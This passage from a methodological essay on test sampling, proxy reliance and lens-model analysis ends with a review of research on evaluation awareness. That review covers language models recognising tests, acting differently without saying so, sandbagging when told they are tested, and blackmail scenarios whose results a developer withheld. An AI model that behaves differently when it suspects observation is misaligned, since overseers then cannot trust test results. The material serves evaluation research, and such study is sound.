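Deployment Simulation looks for faults that are visible in a reply, such as prohibited content. Overreliance on a proxy seldom shows in a reply, because a mark of 5 looks the same whether the grader gave it for substance or for length. To adapt the method to proxies, a tester would have to record the cues in each sampled case and obtain an independent criterion for it. The replayed cases would then provide data for both sides of a lens model analysis.

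### How many cases are enough?

Random samples contain few of the cases in which a proxy misleads. If conflict cases are 2% of use, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 20, and usually between 12 and 29. A small sample may contain none. The chance of at least one conflict case among n is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

and it takes 149 cases for this to reach 95%. Finding one is also very different from measuring the error rate. If the model is wrong on 8 of 20 conflict cases, the observed rate is 40%, but the 95% interval runs from about 22% to 61%.

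A tester who needs a better estimate can sample the conflict cases more heavily. Suppose the tester draws 500 conflict cases and 500 ordinary ones, and the model is wrong on 40% of the former and 5% of the latter. The raw error rate is (200 + 25) / 1,000 = 22.5%. This figure describes the test, in which half the cases are conflicts, and not ordinary use. Weighting each group by its real share gives

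0.02 × 40% + 0.98 × 5% = 5.7%

Both samples have 1,000 cases, but they are useful for estimating different things. The table compares their standard errors, which indicate how far an estimate typically falls from the true value.

| Sample | Standard error for conflict cases | Standard error for the overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 cases at random | 11.0 points | 0.7 points |
| 500 conflict and 500 ordinary cases, reweighted | 2.2 points | 1.0 point |

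The stratified sample measures the model's error on conflict cases five times as precisely, but the overall error rate is slightly less precise because only 500 test cases now represent 98% of real use.

Finding 500 conflict cases is difficult because the tester must know the correct answer to each case to tell whether the proxy and the criterion disagree. If 2% of cases are conflicts, finding 500 would take about 25,000 cases with known answers. The tester can instead group cases by something visible. For example, one group could be essays that are long but use few distinct words, which may be conflict cases more often. The tester then needs correct answers only for the essays drawn from each group. The groups do not have to identify conflict cases perfectly, because the weights correct for the different sampling rates.

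Reweighting depends on knowing how common each group is. If conflict cases were really 4% of use, the overall error would be 6.4%, not 5.7%. When the population changes, the tester can update the shares without running the model again, as long as the cases within each group stay the same. If pupils start to pad their essays in a new way, the old cases no longer represent the group and the tester needs new ones.

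### Modelling the domain

When no usage logs exist, a tester can try to model the population. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, starts with a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs and reports an accuracy of 94%, while another reverses the numbers and reports 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so Wiesbrock calculates the accuracy in use as 90.7%. Both testers could have reached that figure by weighting their cat and dog results by this ratio.

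The example also shows how easy it is to use the wrong reference class. The program classifies photographs, so the weights should reflect the ratio of dog photographs to cat photographs rather than the ratio of dogs to cats. If people photograph their dogs more often than their cats, the accuracy in use will be below 90.7%.

For a more complicated setting, such as a railway line on which a driverless train must detect obstacles, Wiesbrock divides the possible situations into classes by weather, track curvature, signal type and other features. Ideally, the modeller keeps dividing until the system is about equally likely to fail in every situation within a class. Because listing the probability of every combination would be impractical, the modeller states how common each feature is and how some features depend on others, such as temperature on season, and an algorithm calculates the probabilities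 of the combinations. The tester can then draw cases from the model or use it to reweight an existing test.

Weighting cannot make up for a class with no test cases. An average can also hide a class in which the system does badly. Wiesbrock imagines a detector that must miss no more than one person in 100 million. It misses one in 10 billion people with light skin and one in 50 million with dark skin. If the two groups are equally common, the average is about one in 100 million, which meets the requirement, even though the detector misses people with dark skin twice as often as allowed. The requirement must therefore apply to each group separately. The same is true of a proxy that works for most pupils but misjudges those who are learning English.

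Wiesbrock works the method out in detail for part of a railway domain to demonstrate the modelling, but he does not test a working detector. He cites earlier experiments on a simple example in which even a rough statistical model gave better results than a conventional test that covers combinations of features regardless of how often they occur. The approach may not suit open-ended conversations, where nobody can list the relevant features in advance.

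### Efficient cases and plausible ones

Even a perfectly representative sample can be a slow way to learn how a judge weights the cues. McClelland (1999), in *Representative and Efficient Designs*, points out that many ordinary cases hardly distinguish one set of weights from another. A grader who values length and one who values substance will both give a high mark to a long essay with plenty of substance, but they will mark a long essay with little substance differently.

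The gain can be calculated for the earlier population, in which length and substance correlate at 0.5. The gap between an essay's standardised length and its standardised substance then has a standard deviation of 1. An essay two standard deviations above average in length and two below in substance has a gap of 4. Because an essay's contribution to comparing the two weights grows with the square of its gap, this essay contributes 16 times as much as the average essay. But a gap at least that large, in either direction, occurs in only about one essay in 16,000.

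The most informative cases for learning how a university weighs test scores against grades are often absurd, such as an applicant with a perfect score and a grade average of zero, or the reverse. McClelland warns that judges respond arbitrarily to such cases and stop taking the task seriously. He recommends using a smaller representative sample and adding some extreme but plausible cases, such as an applicant with a very good test score and mediocre grades. The researcher can then estimate the weights from all the cases and apply them to a representative set to find out what correlations and accuracy an ordinary sample would have produced.

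That last step assumes that the judge applies the same rule to extreme cases as to ordinary ones. A grader that ignores length until an essay exceeds 600 words and then adds a mark breaks this assumption, as does a model that treats odd essays as suspicious. Cases in the middle of the range are therefore also useful, because researchers need them to tell whether the judge's response to a cue is linear, stepped or curved.

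McClelland was mainly concerned that busy professionals would not work through hundreds of cases. This part of his objection is much weaker for a language model, which will mark as many essays as the tester can pay for. Criterion judgments are now the scarce resource. If specialists need half an hour to judge an essay's quality without being influenced by its length, it makes sense to devote much of their time to the essays that best separate the two cues.

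### Weighting by consequence

McClelland's other objection concerns disasters. Floods that come once in a hundred years are necessarily rare, but people want meteorologists who can predict them, and a representative test would probably never include one. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Islands*, respond to the same problem in tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as databases and email. They propose choosing and weighting scenarios by how often similar situations arise and by how much harm a failure would do. If m(s) is a model's score in scenario s and w(s) is the weight, the overall score is

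T = Σ w(s) m(s) / Σ w(s)

T estimates average performance in use when the weights are proportional to how often each scenario occurs. If the tester gives dangerous scenarios more weight than that, T measures risk instead.

Qi and colleagues have tried only part of this. They wrote 24 scenarios and later expanded the set to 100, all with synthetic data and simulated tools, and rated the severity of each from 1 to 5. The model Qwen3-8B failed 4 of the original 24 scenarios (16.7%). Those 4 accounted for 17 of the 81 severity points, so its risk-weighted failure rate was 21%. Neither rate reflects how often such situations arise. The formula for selecting scenarios is still what they call a "design principle", and they name real deployment logs as the next step.

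Leaving out frequency can reverse the priority of faults. Suppose a fault of severity 5 occurs in one use out of 10,000 and a fault of severity 1 in one out of 100. The first counts five times as much by severity alone, but the second counts twenty times as much when severity is multiplied by frequency. Which ranking is right depends on whether the severity scale measures harm properly. A deleted customer database may be thousands of times worse than a needless refusal, and a scale that stops at 5 can't represent that difference.

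Random sampling is impractical for very rare failures. To be 95% confident that a failure occurs less than once in a million uses, a tester would need about three million random cases without a single failure. The tester can instead estimate how often a dangerous situation arises and how often the model fails in it, then multiply the two rates. For example, if the tester estimates from logs or incident reports that the situation arises once in 100,000 uses, and the model fails in 10% of 500 constructed versions of it, the estimated failure rate is one in a million. This method needs far fewer cases, but its accuracy depends on how closely the constructed situations resemble real ones and on the estimated frequency of the situation, which may be little more than a guess.

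### Mapping the whole design space

Some researchers would study the range of possible situations instead of searching for a single reference class. In *Beyond Playing 20 Questions with Nature* (2022), Almaatouq and five colleagues argue that social scientists have accumulated experiments they cannot compare or combine, because each varies one or two factors in its own setting. Their "integrative design" places experiments in a common space whose dimensions are the features that might matter, so researchers can explore the whole space.

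Holleman, Dhami and colleagues (2023), in *Representative design: A realistic alternative to (systematic) integrative design*, object that integrative design repeats the faults of systematic design on a larger scale. Its design space will include situations that people rarely meet and others that cannot exist, with no indication of which are which. Almaatouq and colleagues praise a study that sampled possible gambles much more densely than earlier work. Holleman and colleagues reply that nobody checked whether those gambles resembled the risks people face, so a denser sample does not make the results more general. Researchers would also have to decide which dimensions belong in the space and which parts to explore first.

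The objection is right about averages. A model's mean error over every combination of essay features doesn't describe any real classroom, just as the raw 22.5% in the earlier example doesn't describe any population of users. But separate error rates for each combination can be useful when the population is uncertain or likely to change. If a tester knows how often a grader is wrong for each combination of length and substance, the tester can weight those rates by the proportions in any school, as Wiesbrock does with cats and dogs. A single representative sample is more limited because it may contain too few of the combinations that are common elsewhere.

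The number of combinations in such a map grows quickly. Ten features with three levels each produce 59,049, before testers repeat any case or vary the wording. The proportions still have to come from observing real use, and a feature left off the map can change the errors at every point on it. Holleman and colleagues would keep systematic experiments, but would have researchers first study how people perform in a representative environment and then change particular features of it to find out what the performance depends on. For an AI grader, that would mean sampling real essays before padding any of them, so that the tester knows which combinations of length and substance the grader will receive.

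## Does representative sampling expose proxy reliance that curated tests hide?

A test can hide reliance on a proxy if the proxy and the better cues agree in nearly all of its cases. The effect can be large, as in the earlier example, where grader A weights substance and length in the right proportion and grader B marks mostly by length.

### Two graders on three tests

Suppose both graders mark three sets of essays that differ only in how strongly length correlates with substance. In a curated test made of clear examples, good essays are nearly always long and poor ones short, and the correlation is 0.9. In a random sample of the original population, it is 0.5. In a factorial test, which combines every level of substance with every level of length, it is 0. Each grader's weights and amount of noise stay the same across the three sets.

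| | Curated test | Representative sample | Factorial test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between substance and length | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Correlation between length and quality | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Achievement of grader A | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Achievement of grader B | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Essays at which the gap equals its 95% margin of error | about 4,000 | about 170 | about 50 |

Achievement is the covariance between marks and quality, divided by their standard deviations. If r is the correlation between substance and length, the covariances are

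A: 0.4625 + 0.15r

B: 0.19 + 0.44r

The terms in r multiply a grader's weight on one cue by quality's weight on the other. For B they sum to 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.44, most of which comes from rewarding length in essays that also have substance. In the curated test, the terms in r account for 68% of B's covariance with quality, compared with 23% of A's. B's covariance therefore falls far more than A's when the two cues become less correlated.

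The curated test hides B's reliance on length almost completely. With normally distributed cues and noise, a tester would need about 4,000 essays before the gap between the graders exceeded its margin of error. Another curated test could exaggerate the problem. If the tester collected mainly long, weak essays and short, strong ones, so that length and quality correlated at −0.5, A would score 0.46 and B −0.04. B's marks would seem unrelated to quality, although they correlate with it at 0.41 in the original population.

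Only the representative sample measures how much B's weighting lowers achievement in present use, a reduction of 0.13. The factorial test detects the problem with the fewest essays, but its gap of 0.29 is more than twice that reduction.

The representative score does not show why B does worse. A grader with A's relative weights could also score 0.41 on the representative test if its marks were noisy enough. That noisy grader would score 0.44, 0.41 and 0.37 across the three tests, while B scores 0.54, 0.41 and 0.21. To tell noise from reliance on length, a tester needs either essays with a different correlation between the cues or a regression of the marks on both cues.

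With exact records of both cues and enough essays, a regression would find B's weight of 0.70 on length in any of the three sets. The curated test's score hides this reliance, but the individual marks reveal it. In practice the tester has only an imperfect rating of substance. If 70% of the variation in that rating is real, the regression gives grader A, whose true weight on length is 0.125, an apparent weight of 0.59 in the curated test, 0.26 in the representative sample and 0.13 in the factorial test. B's apparent weights are 0.82, 0.74 and 0.70, so the curated test makes A, a sound grader, look much more like B.

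### When ordinary cases hide reliance

Real populations can resemble the curated test. Suppose that pupils in one school write at length only when they have a lot to say, so the correlation between substance and length is 0.9. Only about 7% of the essays are longer than average but below average in substance, compared with 17% in the original population. On a random sample from this school, A would score 0.56 and B 0.54. The small gap is correct, because B's reliance on length does little harm in this school.

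If pupils start using a program that lengthens any essay on request, the correlation might fall to 0. As long as quality still depends on the cues as before, A's achievement would drop to 0.50 and B's to 0.21. The earlier random sample did not reveal this risk, because it contained few essays of the kind that later became common. A tester who expects such a change needs more conflict cases than ordinary use supplies.

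### Do judges keep the same weights?

The calculation assumes that the graders use the same weights on every test. Brunswik doubted that people do this. He thought unnatural combinations of cues could change how a person judges, as well as how often the judgement is right. Dhami and colleagues found nine studies that compared weights captured from constructed cases with those captured from more representative ones.

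| Judges and task | Constructed cases | More representative cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students estimating foreign investment | 75 | 75 | 5 of 8 students combined the cues nonlinearly in constructed cases, none of 8 in representative ones |
| San Diego judges setting bail | 8 each | 105 hearings | Three significant cues in constructed cases, one in court |
| Drivers at road junctions | 20 | 2,350 observations | Some agreement, but different weights and combinations |
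| Livestock experts rating pigs | 64 on paper | 8 in photographs | 9 to 11 significant cues on paper, fewer than 3 in photographs |
| Judges sentencing offenders | 72 | About 800 | Different weights, with more cues in constructed cases |
| Students rating cars | 18 | The same 18, altered | Different weights on two of five cues |
| Arbitrators deciding on pay | 32 | 208 | The same order of importance |
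| Doctors assessing mental health | 50 | 90 consultations | No significant difference |
| Members of the public rating shopping centres | 16 each | 29 real centres | The same leading cue, but 4 significant cues in constructed cases and 10 in real ones |

The number of statistically significant cues is poor evidence that judges changed their weights. A regression on eight pigs cannot separate the effects of eleven cues, however many the experts used. Cues in real cases also tend to be correlated, which makes the estimate of each weight less precise and less likely to reach significance. The judges setting bail could therefore have used the same three cues in court as on paper.

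The study of cars is more informative because the same people judged similar cases, and the main difference was the correlation between cues. Moore and Holbrook asked 62 students to rate 18 imaginary cars whose features were uncorrelated and, a month later, the same cars altered so that their features were correlated more plausibly. The weights students gave to two features changed, and two further studies replicated this. However, weights from either set predicted the students' ratings of 17 other cars equally well.

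Dhami and colleagues draw no definite conclusion from the nine studies. The results suggest that judges sometimes change how they weight cues when the design changes, though this may have little effect on their answers. The studies do not show whether representative cases reveal excessive use of a weak proxy, because they compare two sets of captured weights with each other, not with cue validities.

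### Overconfidence and misleading questions

Psychologists have better evidence about overconfidence, the amount by which people's average confidence exceeds the percentage of their answers that are correct. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) explained it through cue validity in *Probabilistic Mental Models*. The football-team cue described earlier correctly indicates the larger of two German cities 90% of the time, so someone who relies on it should be 90% confident. If a tester chooses questions so that the cue is wrong half the time, the same person will be 90% confident and 50% correct.

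Gigerenzer and colleagues gave 80 students in Konstanz two sets of questions. One was a typical set of 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study. The other covered all 300 pairs of 25 cities that the researchers drew at random from the 65 largest in West Germany.

| | General-knowledge questions | Random pairs of cities |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 66.7% | 70.8% |
| Correct answers | 52.9% | 71.7% |
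| Overconfidence, in points | 13.8 | −0.9 |
| Overconfidence in a repeat with 97 new students | 15.4 | 2.8 |

Confidence differed by only 4 points between the sets, while accuracy differed by 19. Warning students about overconfidence had no detectable effect, and a prize for the best performance did not reduce it. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, report that a separate 1994 study by Juslin also found overconfidence close to zero with randomly sampled questions.

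The students also estimated how many questions they had answered correctly in each set of 50. Their estimates were about 1 too low for the general-knowledge questions and about 9 too low for the city questions. Gigerenzer and colleagues argue that people judge such totals from their experience of tests, which usually contain difficult and misleading questions. Random sampling removed one error but produced another, because the students did not know that the questions were a fair sample.

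In these experiments, people's trust in their cues was roughly right for German cities but looked excessive on questions chosen to be hard. This supports Brunswik's view that the choice of cases can change a conclusion about judgement. However, the selected questions exaggerated overreliance, whereas the curated essays in the earlier example hide it.

Hindsight bias, the tendency to believe that one would have known an answer after learning it, shows a similar pattern. Dhami and colleagues describe experiments by Winman in which students saw the correct answer to a question, such as which of two countries has the higher life expectancy, and stated which answer they would have given. On selected questions, 14 of 20 students claimed higher accuracy in hindsight than in foresight, compared with 3 of 20 on randomly sampled questions. The choice of cases may matter less for perception, since the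 few direct comparisons that Dhami and colleagues cite found little or no difference.

### Is the difference only one of difficulty?

The general-knowledge questions were much harder than the questions about cities, and overconfidence usually rises with difficulty. Brenner, Koehler and colleagues (1996) argued in *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments* that difficulty explained most of the result. They cited an experiment by Griffin and Tversky, who drew pairs of American states at random and asked people which had the larger population. Average confidence was 75% and accuracy was 68%, and overconfidence was greater on harder questions about the states' education levels and voting rates.

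Brenner and colleagues also examined 25 sets of results that Juslin and others had obtained with random sampling. Across all 25, average confidence was close to average accuracy. But people were overconfident in all five sets with accuracy of 65% or less, by an average of 7 points, and underconfident in all four sets with accuracy above 78%, by an average of 5 points. An average error near zero can hide errors in both directions. Brenner and colleagues also objected that nobody knows how to define the population of questions that makes up a field of knowledge.

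Juslin and colleagues answered with a larger review, which covered 95 selected samples of questions and 35 random ones.

| | Selected samples | Random samples |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 73% | 73% |
| Correct answers | 64% | 72% |
| Overconfidence, in points | 9 | 1 |
| Average size of the error, ignoring its direction | 10 | 3 |
| Overconfidence in hard samples matched at 65% correct | 10 | 5 |

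The last row is the most relevant to the objection because it compares samples of equal difficulty. Random sampling was still associated with half as much overconfidence, so difficulty does not explain the whole difference. However, the comparison includes only 12 random samples, and the original studies differed in many other ways.

Juslin and colleagues attribute much of the remaining link between overconfidence and difficulty to the method of measurement. The confidence scale starts at 50%, so a person who is guessing can err only upwards. Overconfidence is calculated as confidence minus accuracy, so a set of questions that happens to produce few correct answers automatically shows more overconfidence. In random samples from their own laboratory, overconfidence fell by 0.63 points for each additional point of accuracy. After they corrected for both problems, the figure was 0.20 and the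 interval included zero.

In *Recognition judgments and the performance of the recognition heuristic*, Hoffrage (2011) reports two earlier experiments that held the sampling method constant. In one, 100 students compared pairs of famous people. They were right 57.1% of the time about who had lived longer and 73.5% about who was born first. Overconfidence was 5.2 points on the lifespan questions and 3.3 on the birth-order questions, a small difference given how much harder the lifespan questions were.

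In the other experiment, German students were about equally accurate on randomly chosen German and American cities (75.7% and 76.0%). They were overconfident by 3.8 percentage points about the German cities and underconfident by 3.7 points about the American ones. Random sampling removes the tester's bias towards misleading questions, but it cannot ensure that people know how much to trust their cues.

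### Grammar as a proxy for the subject

Experiments on language models show hidden reliance more clearly. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) examined whether models use the grammatical pattern of a question as a proxy for its topic. In their opening example, a model answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" Some models give the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a meaningless string with the same sequence of parts of speech.

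To study this in a controlled setting, Shaib and colleagues took facts from Wikipedia and gave each kind of fact, such as a place's country or a book's author, its own grammatical pattern. They fine-tuned three sizes of the open model OLMo 2 on 21,606 examples. They then tested the models on facts in their usual pattern, in another subject's pattern, with key words replaced by antonyms, and paraphrased with different grammar. The table gives the share of correct answers. The last two columns keep each fact within its own subject.

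| Parameters | Usual pattern | Another subject's pattern | Antonyms | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| 7 billion | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 13 billion | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.84 |

Developers often test a model on examples set aside at random from its training data. Such a test represents the training population well, and here it would have shown about 93% accuracy. The reliance on grammar appeared only when the researchers separated grammar from subject, as a factorial test does. Changing the meaning while keeping the grammar barely affected the score. But nonsense wording lowered it to between 0.13 and 0.24, so the Paris example is more extreme than the typical result for these models.

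Testing the model with another subject's grammatical pattern may overstate the fault. Shaib and colleagues deliberately used neutral wording, such as saying that one thing has "a fundamental association" with another, to avoid revealing the subject. This left the grammatical pattern as one of the few clues to which fact was the right answer. Even a careful reader who had learned from these examples might use it, and might be unsure whether a question in the new pattern should be answered with a country or something else. The drop from 0.93 to 0.42 shows that the model uses grammar, but part of that use may be warranted.

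Models without this special training gave less uniform results. When the grammatical pattern came from elsewhere, OLMo 2 7B's score with reworded instructions fell from 0.85 to 0.48 on classifying the sentiment of tweets and from 0.61 to 0.46 on judging whether one sentence implies another. Llama 4 Maverick barely changed on the second task (0.84 and 0.81). On the tweets it scored 0.33 with synonyms and 0.83 with nonsense wording, and this odd result makes its use of grammar hard to interpret. Shaib and colleagues also report signs of the same reliance in GPT-4o.

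### Benchmarks on which the proxy still works

Many tests of machine-learning models use cases from somewhere new, such as another hospital, to expose unreliable cues. This helps only if the cues behave differently there. In the essay example, moving the test to another school reveals nothing about grader B if substance and length correlate at 0.9 in both schools.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many popular benchmarks have this defect. On these benchmarks, models that do better on familiar data usually do better on new data too, a pattern called accuracy on the line. Researchers had taken this as a sign that unreliable cues seldom cause much harm, but Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues argue that the new data lack the changes that would make those cues harmful.

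Whether a random sample exposes proxy reliance depends on the reference class it is drawn from. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a case involving chest X-rays. A model learned to detect collapsed lungs from a collection in which many of the affected patients already had a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat the condition. The tube is a valid cue in that collection, but undiagnosed patients, who need the model most, don't have one. A random sample of the hospital's stored X-rays would preserve the tube's validity and could give the model a good score, while a random sample of X-rays awaiting a first diagnosis would expose the model's reliance on the tube.

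Reversing a cue gives the strongest signal of proxy reliance. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024) gives theoretical evidence that a benchmark is informative when the new data reverse or sufficiently weaken the unreliable cue's link with the answer. In earlier experiments in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence* (2022), models classified images whose colour usually indicated the answer. They did well on sets where colour agreed with the answer at strengths of 90% and 80%, but poorly on a set where the 90% relation was reversed.

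*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added artificial correlations to clinical data. When the correlation was extreme, a normally trained model relied on it completely and did worse than chance once the researchers reversed it. A comparison model did exceptionally well in the test environment, but it relied completely on the correlation found there. Its score would be a fair estimate of its performance in that environment but a very poor one wherever the correlation differed.

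An average over mixed cases can also hide reliance on the proxy. Suppose the proxy points to the right answer in 80% of cases. One model is right 80% of the time, whether the proxy is right or wrong. Another is right in 95% of cases where the proxy is right and 40% of cases where it is wrong. The second model has higher overall accuracy, 84%, even though it fails in most cases where the proxy is wrong.

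Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard test sets for groups of cases in which the usual pattern breaks down. They found groups, sometimes more than half of a test set, in which models with higher accuracy on familiar data had lower accuracy on the new data. Such a search is likely to find some groups by chance, so it is important that the cases in a group also share a recognisable meaning, as the researchers report.

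Stanford HAI's account recommends preferring benchmarks without accuracy on the line, avoiding averaging over datasets, and choosing models by tests that reflect their intended use. The first and last recommendations can conflict. If a proxy remains valid where people will use the model, a representative test there may well show accuracy on the line. That test is suitable for estimating how often the model will be right, but not for detecting reliance on the proxy. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that the same score can support one claim and not another. For example, scores on mathematical olympiad problems are better evidence that a model can solve textbook algebra than that it reasons like a human expert.

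### How to test Brunswik's claim directly

None of these AI studies tests Brunswik's claim directly. Shaib and colleagues recombined cues but did not sample the questions people ask, and the benchmark studies looked for failures in existing collections. A direct test would give the same models both curated cases and a random sample from a stated reference class, then check which results better predicted the models' later performance in that class.

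Essay grading would suit such a test. Researchers could train several graders to give essay length different known weights, including one grader whose weights are sensible but whose marks are noisy. Each grader would mark a published benchmark, a random sample of one school district's essays, and copies of those sampled essays with length and substance changed independently. Specialists who judge separate passages would again provide the criterion, making the same number of judgements for every set.

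The following term, the researchers would draw a new random sample from the same district and measure each grader's achievement on it. If Brunswik's claim is right, the first random sample will forecast these results better than the benchmark does. If the benchmark also shows a smaller gap between the proportionate grader and the length-heavy one than the new sample does, it has hidden the reliance on length, whereas a larger gap means it has exaggerated that reliance. With graders as different as A and B, about 340 essays would give an 80% chance of detecting the gap in a population like the original one.

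The dispute over overconfidence suggests that the researchers should repeat the comparison on benchmark and sampled essays of equal difficulty, because graders may also differ in how they handle hard essays. They should also estimate each grader's weights separately in each set. If the weights stay the same, differences between the scores come from the cases. If a grader relies on length in the random sample but not in the benchmark, a correction based only on how common each kind of essay is will give the wrong forecast.

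The test should also include a district where pupils have begun to pad their essays. The original random sample should overestimate the achievement, in that district, of the grader that relies heavily on length. The altered copies should give a better forecast if the researchers weight them by the combinations of length and substance found there and if the grader scores the copies as it would real essays.

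## What if a model can tell a test from real use?

A test predicts a model's behaviour in real use only if the model treats the test cases as it would real ones. Constructed cases often have features that are rare in real use, such as a placeholder company name, a story that leaves nothing unexplained, or a moral dilemma with all the relevant evidence in one email. A model may respond to these features as cues that it is being tested.

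In the lens model, the criterion here is whether the case is a test, and each feature of the case is a cue with some validity. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) groups the reasons models give for suspecting a test into three categories: artificial inputs such as mock websites, questions remembered from a published benchmark, and inferences about what the questioner wants to find out. These cues are only partly valid because real users also paste in exam questions, and some test chatbots for fun.

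### Recognising, saying and acting

A model can recognise a test, say that it has recognised one, and act differently because of it. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) stresses that these are separate, and a little algebra shows why this matters for measurement. Suppose a model treats a share s of test cases as tests, and a share f of the cases in real use. It misbehaves at a rate of b_T when it treats a case as a test and b_R when it treats a case as real. If the cases are otherwise alike, then

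rate in use − rate in the test = (s − f)(b_R − b_T)

The error in a test result is the product of two factors. The first is how much more often the model takes test cases to be tests than it does real cases, which depends on how much more test-like the test cases look. The second is how much the model's behaviour changes when it takes a case to be a test. If either factor is zero, the test result is accurate. Suppose a model treats 99% of test cases and 5% of real ones as tests, and misbehaves 10 percentage points more often when it takes a case to be real. The test then understates misbehaviour in real use by 9.4 percentage points.

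### How well models recognise tests

Needham and colleagues (2025) ran the first large study of whether models can tell tests from real use. They showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked which kind each was. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) report in *EvalDetectBench* that the best model's AUC was 0.83, so it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one 83% of the time. For agent transcripts, the best AUC was 0.95. Humans scored about 0.92.

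Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 746 newer transcripts and 12 models, whose AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model from each of three companies scored higher than its predecessors. Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper bound, because a model that can't identify a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that asking afterwards does not show whether the model recognised the test while it was answering.

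The models' verdicts also depended on which model had written the replies. In a separate experiment on real conversations, every model rated those with Claude Opus 4.5 the least test-like, and the choice of replying model accounted for 11% of the variation in the scores. A transcript's style can therefore make it look like a test, whatever its purpose.

Evidence from internal states has a similar weakness, because researchers usually train a probe to distinguish benchmark questions from users' requests, which differ in format as well as purpose. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) used a factorial design to vary format and purpose separately, with a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the share of each kind of text that each of two probes classified as tests.

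| Text | Usual probe | Probe trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from a dialogue test | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Users' requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Users' requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe had learned the format. The other probe looks much better, but its training and test texts came from the same four collections, so it may have learned to tell the collections apart. Neither probe classified any prompt from two well-known safety benchmarks as a test. By contrast, *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) found that probes on the larger Llama 3.3 70B classified safety tests correctly. The two studies used different models and training texts, so it is unclear why their results differ.

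### What models say about being in a test

Developers and outside testers often count how many transcripts mention the possibility of a test, but this count is hard to interpret. In *Value Leakage* (2026), 5.1% of Claude Opus 4.8's raw reasoning traces showed clear recognition of a test, compared with 2.6% of the summarised traces. A tester who sees only summaries could miss about half of the cases.

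Many models rarely mention tests. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, gave six open models 1,000 questions from an honesty benchmark, and at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign that the model recognized a test. Probes could separate test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models (each model's best AUC was above 0.7), but a prompt's probe score hardly predicted whether the model would mention a test. The test and ordinary prompts also differed in format, which weakens the evidence that the models recognized tests without saying so.

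Montoya, Haskins and Adams provide a clearer case in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They studied two models that had been deliberately trained to add type hints (labels for the kind of value a variable holds) to computer code more often in apparent tests than in apparent real use. They then regenerated parts of the models' reasoning until no detectable mention of a test remained. The models still added type hints more often in apparent tests, by 7 percentage points in one model and 65 in the other. This shows that a model can act on a test cue without mentioning it, but not that ordinary models do, because these two were trained to behave differently in tests.

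System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, now include such measurements. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Sonnet 5 mentions tests significantly more often than earlier models did. The company also examined the internal states of Claude Mythos Preview. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of that system card, reports that the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. It openly mentioned tests about 30% more often than Claude Opus 4.6 did, but Anthropic attributes this mainly to more refusals and a new way of phrasing them.

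A test result can be unusable if the model recognises the test. In the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic withheld the full results of scenarios that tempted the model to commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame someone. The model had clearly recognised all three scenarios as tests, so Anthropic did not trust its answers to show how it would behave in real situations of that kind.

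### Does recognition change behaviour?

In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) located internal signals associated with test recognition and strengthened or weakened them. This changed how the models behaved on safety tasks, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. A model that recognises a test may try to pass it, or it may comply with a harmful request because the request seems to have no real consequences. A safety test can therefore understate or overstate how much a model would misbehave in real use.

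*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a similar experiment that Anthropic ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the researchers suppressed internal features linked to fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more, as one would expect if recognising tests had been restraining it. But a model may also need those features to notice that a genuine request is suspicious, so suppressing them could worsen its behaviour for another reason.

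Telling the model that it is being tested is a simpler intervention. *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (2026) found that this notice made models less likely to distort information or take risky routes to a goal, but slightly more likely to underperform. The notice is a much stronger cue than a placeholder name, so these results show that models can respond to test status, but don't measure how strongly they respond to the hints in a typical test.

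### Changing the realism and keeping the task

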